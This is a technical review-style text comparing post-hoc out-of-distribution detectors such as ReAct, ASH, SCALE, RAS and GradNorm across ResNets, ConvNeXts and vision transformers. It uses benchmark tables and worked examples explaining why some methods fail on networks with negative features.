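Researchers developed ReAct, ASH and SCALE mainly on ResNets, whose penultimate features are never negative because they come from a ReLU. Many newer classifiers have no ReLU at that point. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and only two, a ResNet-152 and a RegNet, have penultimate features that are never negative.

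Guglielmo and Masana tested the methods on four newer networks as well as the ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 and the two sizes of ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across the image. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the five ImageNet-1k test sets of OpenOOD v1.5:

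| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| DICE | 83.80 | 43.32 | 57.78 | 58.10 | 75.53 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 47.50 | 31.01 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
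| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

### Clipping on newer networks

ReAct beats the plain energy score on all five networks, by 3 points on the ResNet-50 and by 21 on ConvNeXt-B. The gain on ConvNeXt-B is large mainly because energy does badly there. Kim and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-B and got 57.63% for energy, 80.10% for ReAct and 80.33% for MSP. MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, so that level seems to make the energy score less reliable on this network, and clipping roughly corrects the problem. On ViT-B/16, MSP reaches 81.03% in Guglielmo and Masana's tables, two points more than ReAct. On a transformer, ReAct could therefore improve greatly on energy and still be no better than MSP, the oldest baseline.

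Clipping sometimes makes detection worse. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the energy score's AUROC from 90.00% to 89.31%. On DeiT3-B, another transformer, Kim and colleagues measured a drop from 77.71% to 74.73%. The largest loss was on a RegNet, a convolutional network, for which *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports 92.09% for energy and 83.62% for ReAct.

### Why pruning and scaling collapse

ASH-S falls from 89.68% on the ResNet-50 to 22.68% on ViT-B/16, far below chance, so it usually ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. Reversing the sign of its score would give 77.32%, which is better than energy, but a user without unfamiliar images to test on could not tell that the sign was wrong. Kim and colleagues got 22.89% in their own tests.

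The usual explanation is that negative features break the ratio Q/Qₚ, which ASH-S and SCALE use to set their scaling factor. Positive and negative values cancel in Q, so Q can be near zero or negative, and the ratio no longer measures how evenly the features are spread. This is likely in ViT and Swin, another transformer, because they end with a LayerNorm, which centres each image's features around zero.

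Here are two vectors of eight features, with p = 50 so that the top four count towards Qₚ:

| | Even vector | Spiky vector |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.7, −0.8, −0.9, −1 | 4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −3 |
| Q | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qₚ | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Q/Qₚ | 0 | 0.22 |
| SCALE's factor, exp(Q/Qₚ) | 1.00 | 1.24 |

SCALE should give the even vector the larger factor, but here the spiky one gets it.

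The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because ASH-P doesn't use it and does just as badly on ViT-B/16 (22.32%). Guglielmo and Masana list ASH-P as suitable for transformers, but their own results contradict this. The cause is probably pruning itself. In a ReLU network, the lowest activations are closest to zero, so removing them loses little, but in a transformer they are the most negative and can be as large in magnitude as the highest. A strongly negative feature multiplied by a negative weight adds to a class's logit, and pruning removes that contribution. VRA, which sets low activations to zero as well as clipping high ones, fails in a similar way, with an AUROC of 41.40% on ViT-B/16 in Kim and colleagues' tests.

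ReAct and RAS have neither problem. ReAct's limit works for features of either sign, although it cuts only the positive peaks. RAS uses only the order of the features and replaces values at both ends. Replacing both ends may be why RAS beats ReAct on both ConvNeXts and the ViT, where unfamiliar images can have negative peaks too. RAS changes clean accuracy by at most 0.13 points on the five networks. AdaSCALE has a slightly higher AUROC than RAS on each of the four newer networks (82.43% against 81.48% on the ViT, for example), but it needs a backward pass for every image.

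### The absolute-value correction

Kim and colleagues looked at the features of several networks with negative values and found that unfamiliar images tend to have more extreme features on both sides of zero. They therefore compute SCALE's ratio from absolute values:

r = Σ|hᵢ| / Σ|hᵢ| over the features with |hᵢ| > P,

where P is the p-th percentile of the absolute values. The method then multiplies the original features, signs included, by exp(r). On a ReLU network nothing changes. In the example above, the even vector's ratio becomes 6.8/3.8 = 1.79 and the spiky one's 8.2/7.6 = 1.08. The factors are then 5.99 and 2.94, in the right order.

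An earlier fix, from LTS, sets negative features to zero before computing the ratio. Both vectors in the example then have a ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio doesn't distinguish them.

The full method also subtracts λA from r, where λ is a setting to tune. Leaving out the bias, the top logit is a sum of products, each a weight times a feature, and A is the share of their total absolute size that comes from negative products. If the positive products add up to 5 and the negative ones to −1, the logit is 4 and A is 1/6. If they add up to 12 and −8, the logit is still 4, but A is 0.4. Kim and colleagues call A "anti-coherence" and found that it tends to be higher for unfamiliar images.

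The table gives average AUROC on the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets for seven networks with negative features. Swin, DeiT3 and BEiTv2 are transformers.

| Network | MSP | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | SCALE, negatives set to zero | SCALE, absolute values | Absolute values and anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62 | 72.05 | 78.71 | 68.31 | 78.73 | 81.59 | 82.92 |
| Swin-B | 79.33 | 64.20 | 81.47 | 63.58 | 76.06 | 77.51 | 83.29 |
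| SwinV2-B | 81.75 | 72.82 | 84.87 | 51.24 | 76.72 | 81.05 | 85.06 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01 | 77.71 | 74.73 | 80.49 | 80.19 | 80.49 | 83.44 |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81 | 78.72 | 84.94 | 66.84 | 75.38 | 81.17 | 86.00 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33 | 57.63 | 80.10 | 64.32 | 79.62 | 81.45 | 86.32 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.47 | 66.60 | 77.71 | 50.79 | 67.30 | 80.89 | 82.52 |

Taking absolute values raised SCALE's AUROC by 13 to 30 points on six of the seven networks and left it unchanged on DeiT3-B. The largest gain was on EfficientNet-B1, which is surprising because its activation function has a lower bound and its features lack the long negative tail that motivated the correction. The correction may help more by avoiding cancellation in the sums than by measuring both tails.

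The correction alone beats MSP on only three of the seven networks. With anti-coherence added, the method beats MSP on all seven, though by less than half a point on DeiT3-B. Anti-coherence also helps on CIFAR-10, where the features are never negative, so taking absolute values changes nothing. There it raises AUROC from SCALE's 86.21% to 91.62%, above energy's 89.64%. On CIFAR-100, however, the method does worse than several baselines.

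When the training data are available, detectors that measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes do better than even the corrected method on most of these networks. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis method reaches 86.77%, compared with 82.92% for the corrected SCALE with anti-coherence. The order is reversed on the ResNet-50, where Mahalanobis reaches 66.58% and the corrected SCALE with anti-coherence reaches 90.65%.

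How well a detector works depends on the model's weights as well as its architecture. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, measured an AUROC of 95.2% on iNaturalist for the energy score with a Swin-B from Microsoft. Kim and colleagues measured 67.79% on the same test set with different Swin-B weights.

### GradNorm on later benchmarks

In 2021, GradNorm had the best averages on every network in Huang and colleagues' main comparisons, but later benchmarks did not reproduce that lead. The table gives average AUROC. The Guglielmo and Masana rows come from OpenOOD v1.5's public leaderboard. The three papers average over different test sets, so figures can be compared only within a row.

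| Network and training set | Comparison | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Guglielmo and Masana | 78.60 | 80.15 | 69.47 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 74.4 | 77.2 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | Guglielmo and Masana | 87.41 | 87.51 | 79.66 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | Guglielmo and Masana | 81.55 | 84.03 | 83.34 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | Yang and colleagues | 78.8 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
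| RegNet, ImageNet-1k | Gursoy and Mansard | 87.13 | 92.09 | 56.86 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | Guglielmo and Masana | 81.03 | 72.35 | 40.76 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | Yang and colleagues | 79.9 | 79.3 | 51.8 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-1k | Guglielmo and Masana | 82.48 | 78.08 | 40.32 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1k | Yang and colleagues | 85.0 | 84.0 | 39.3 |

GradNorm comes close to energy only on the ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues compared 17 detectors over five set-ups, and GradNorm had the lowest overall average. It also fails on CIFAR-10 with OpenOOD's ResNet-18, where its AUROC is 54.43% against CIFAR-100 images and 53.91% against images of house numbers. Energy reaches 86.36% and 91.79% on the same sets.

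On the ResNet-50, the choice of test sets explains much of the difference from 2021:

| Test set | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.41 | 90.63 | 93.89 |
| Textures | 82.43 | 88.70 | 92.05 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.86 | 89.06 | 84.82 |
| NINCO | 79.95 | 79.70 | 74.02 |
| SSB-hard | 72.09 | 72.08 | 71.90 |

GradNorm still beats energy by more than three points on iNaturalist and Textures, the two sets that OpenOOD v1.5 kept from the original suite, but loses to it on all three newer sets.

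The definition of FPR matters too. On the ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues report a lower FPR for GradNorm (54.9%) than for energy (67.7%), but the OpenOOD leaderboard reports a higher one (60.31% against 50.46%). The test sets differ, and apparently the definitions of FPR do too. OpenOOD's figure depends on the highest-scoring unfamiliar images, while the usual FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring familiar images. GradNorm seems to raise the scores of hard familiar images but leave some unfamiliar images with very high scores.

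### What might explain GradNorm's failures

None of these comparisons tests a cause, but GradNorm's two factors, the feature size U and the distance from uniform V, suggest a possible one. On CIFAR-10, V changes little as confidence falls. A prediction split evenly between two of the ten classes has half the MSP of a fully confident one, but its V is 16 instead of 18, so a moderate difference in U can outweigh the difference in V.

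On these networks, U may also be larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, the reverse of the intended order. In the ResNet-18s, the high activations tend to be lower for unfamiliar images, while the low activations tend to be higher. U would be larger for unfamiliar images if the total increase across the many low activations exceeded the total decrease across the few high ones. Igoe and colleagues' small-image tests fit this explanation, since multiplying V by the feature norm lowered AUROC in five of their six pairings.

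In ViT and Swin, LayerNorm standardises the spread of each image's features before applying a learned rescaling, which removes much of the variation in size that U is supposed to measure. That could make U uninformative, but it would not by itself push AUROC down to 40%. V may be part of the reason. Consider two predictions over 1,000 classes:

| Prediction | MSP | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one class, the rest shared evenly by the other 999 | 0.9 | 1,798 |
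| 0.1 for each of ten classes | 0.1 | 1,980 |

MSP scores the first prediction as far more familiar, but V scores the second slightly higher. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a network to produce the first pattern for familiar images. If the networks in these tests were trained this way, V could score unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones. Measuring U and V separately on a transformer would test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the RegNet result shows that GradNorm's failures are not limited to transformers.

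### Near-OOD and far-OOD test sets

Most detectors do much worse on near-OOD than on far-OOD sets. On the ResNet-50, GradNorm's AUROC is 73.0% on the near-OOD sets and 90.3% on the far-OOD ones, and the clipping and scaling methods show gaps of similar size. On newer networks the gap depends on the detector. These averages come from Guglielmo and Masana's results for each test set:

| Method | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ConvNeXt-B, near | ConvNeXt-B, far |
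|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.4 | 79.0 | 65.2 | 55.5 |
| ReAct | 69.3 | 85.7 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| SCALE | 59.1 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| RAS | 72.2 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 90.6 |

On ConvNeXt-B, the energy score detects far-OOD inputs less well than near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into "near" and "far" by how well existing detectors did on them, so the labels partly depend on those detectors and the networks they ran on.

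Results also differ between the two near-OOD sets. On the ViT, a version of the Mahalanobis method that subtracts a general background distance reaches an AUROC of 87.31% on NINCO but only 72.87% on SSB-hard. The highest AUROC on SSB-hard in Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet-1k tables is 77.24%, from SCALE on the ResNet-50.

The ranking of methods depends on the test set as well as the network. On the ResNet-50, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training features has a higher AUROC than MSP on Textures (97.09% against 82.43%) but a lower one on SSB-hard (62.57% against 72.09%). On EfficientNet-B0, clipping raises the energy score's AUROC on Textures from 77.34% to 93.51% but lowers it on SSB-hard from 71.75% to 68.22%. RAS also does worse than energy on SSB-hard with the ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-T. These losses are hard to see in averages that include three far-OOD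 sets and only two near-OOD ones.

### Known objects in the unfamiliar sets

Older OOD sets contain some pictures of ImageNet-1k classes. When a detector correctly accepts one of these pictures as in-distribution, the benchmark counts it as an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore inspected every image in NINCO.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if these pictures score like ordinary familiar ones. Suppose they make up a share q of the set, and the detector's true figures on the rest are AUROC A and FPR95 F. The benchmark then reports

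AUROC = (1 − q)·A + q/2 and FPR95 = (1 − q)·F + 0.95q.

With q = 10%, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of 95% and an FPR95 of 9.5%. A detector with a reported FPR95 of 31% would really accept about 24% of the unfamiliar images.

The formula also limits q, because no detector's reported AUROC can exceed 1 − q/2. SCALE reaches 98.00% on iNaturalist with the ResNet-50, so under this assumption at most 4% of iNaturalist could be mislabelled. The limit is much looser for the Places scenes, where the best detector in Yang and colleagues' breakdown for Swin-B reaches 85.0%, so up to 30% could be mislabelled.

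Errors of this kind reduce the differences between detectors without changing their ranking, as long as every detector scores the mislabelled pictures like familiar ones. Some detectors may not, because in a street scene with a small car in one corner, one detector might respond to the car, which is a known object, and another to the street. Removing such pictures could then change the ranking.

### When altered pictures count as familiar

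Detectors also move up or down the ranking when the in-distribution side includes blurred, restyled or newly collected pictures of known classes. For the ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report these AUROCs, averaged over the same five OOD sets:

| Method | Ordinary test | With altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.55 | 67.71 |
| Energy | 84.03 | 66.67 |
| GradNorm | 83.34 | 75.17 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 73.64 |
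| RAS | 86.55 | 70.25 |

GradNorm loses only 8 points, compared with 17 for energy, and ranks second among 22 methods, behind a version of ASH. This is its best result in any of the later comparisons. In the same test on ImageNet-200, GradNorm scores 63.17%, ahead of ReAct at 60.86% and energy at 58.96%, although all three scores are weak. GradNorm may therefore be more useful than expected from its standard benchmark results for a ResNet that must handle poor-quality photographs of known classes.

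### Pathology slides

The GradNorm and ReAct results so far come from photographs and small images of objects, digits and letters. Medical images raise different problems. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on more than 14,700 microscope slides from five collections. One slide can contain tumour, healthy tissue and fat side by side, so part of an unfamiliar slide may look familiar. Hospitals also stain and scan tissue differently, which changes how a known disease looks. A new class, such as a rare cancer in the same organ, can also be very similar to the known ones.

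Their own detector, ZIO, uses a large model trained on pathology images and text. For each known diagnosis, it averages a vector computed from the name with one computed from a single example slide. A new slide's score is its highest similarity to any of these averages. ZIO did better than 40 existing detectors.

The comparison may understate what post hoc methods can do. Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the large model's output vectors and ran the existing detectors on it, because most of these detectors were designed for ResNets. An output vector is a list of numbers with no spatial layout, so a network built for images is an unusual classifier for it. Some of the detectors' errors may come from the ResNet-18 rather than from the detectors.

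### Adversarially altered images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. Gursoy and Mansard tested whether detectors flag such images, using ten ways of altering ImageNet photographs. The table gives average AUROC for telling altered photographs from unaltered ones:

| Method | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
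|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.64 | 61.40 | 58.43 | 59.99 |
| Energy | 54.60 | 70.29 | 59.57 | 59.40 |
| GradNorm | 51.51 | 47.04 | 53.13 | 48.55 |
| ReAct | 56.15 | 62.55 | 58.39 | 61.84 |
| SCALE | 56.36 | 62.34 | 59.10 | 56.80 |
| TriScore | 62.11 | 72.04 | 63.11 | 65.91 |

GradNorm is close to chance on all four networks. ReAct does slightly better than energy on two of them and worse on the other two. A successful alteration can leave the classifier confident in the wrong label, and all of these scores except TriScore depend largely on how strongly the network favours some class.

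TriScore, Gursoy and Mansard's detector, combines an energy score with measures of how close the prediction is to changing and whether it stays the same when the picture is flipped or cropped. It has the best average on every network, but it still misranks more than a quarter of the pairs. The alterations in this test were aimed only at the classifier, and Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who also tries to fool the detector.
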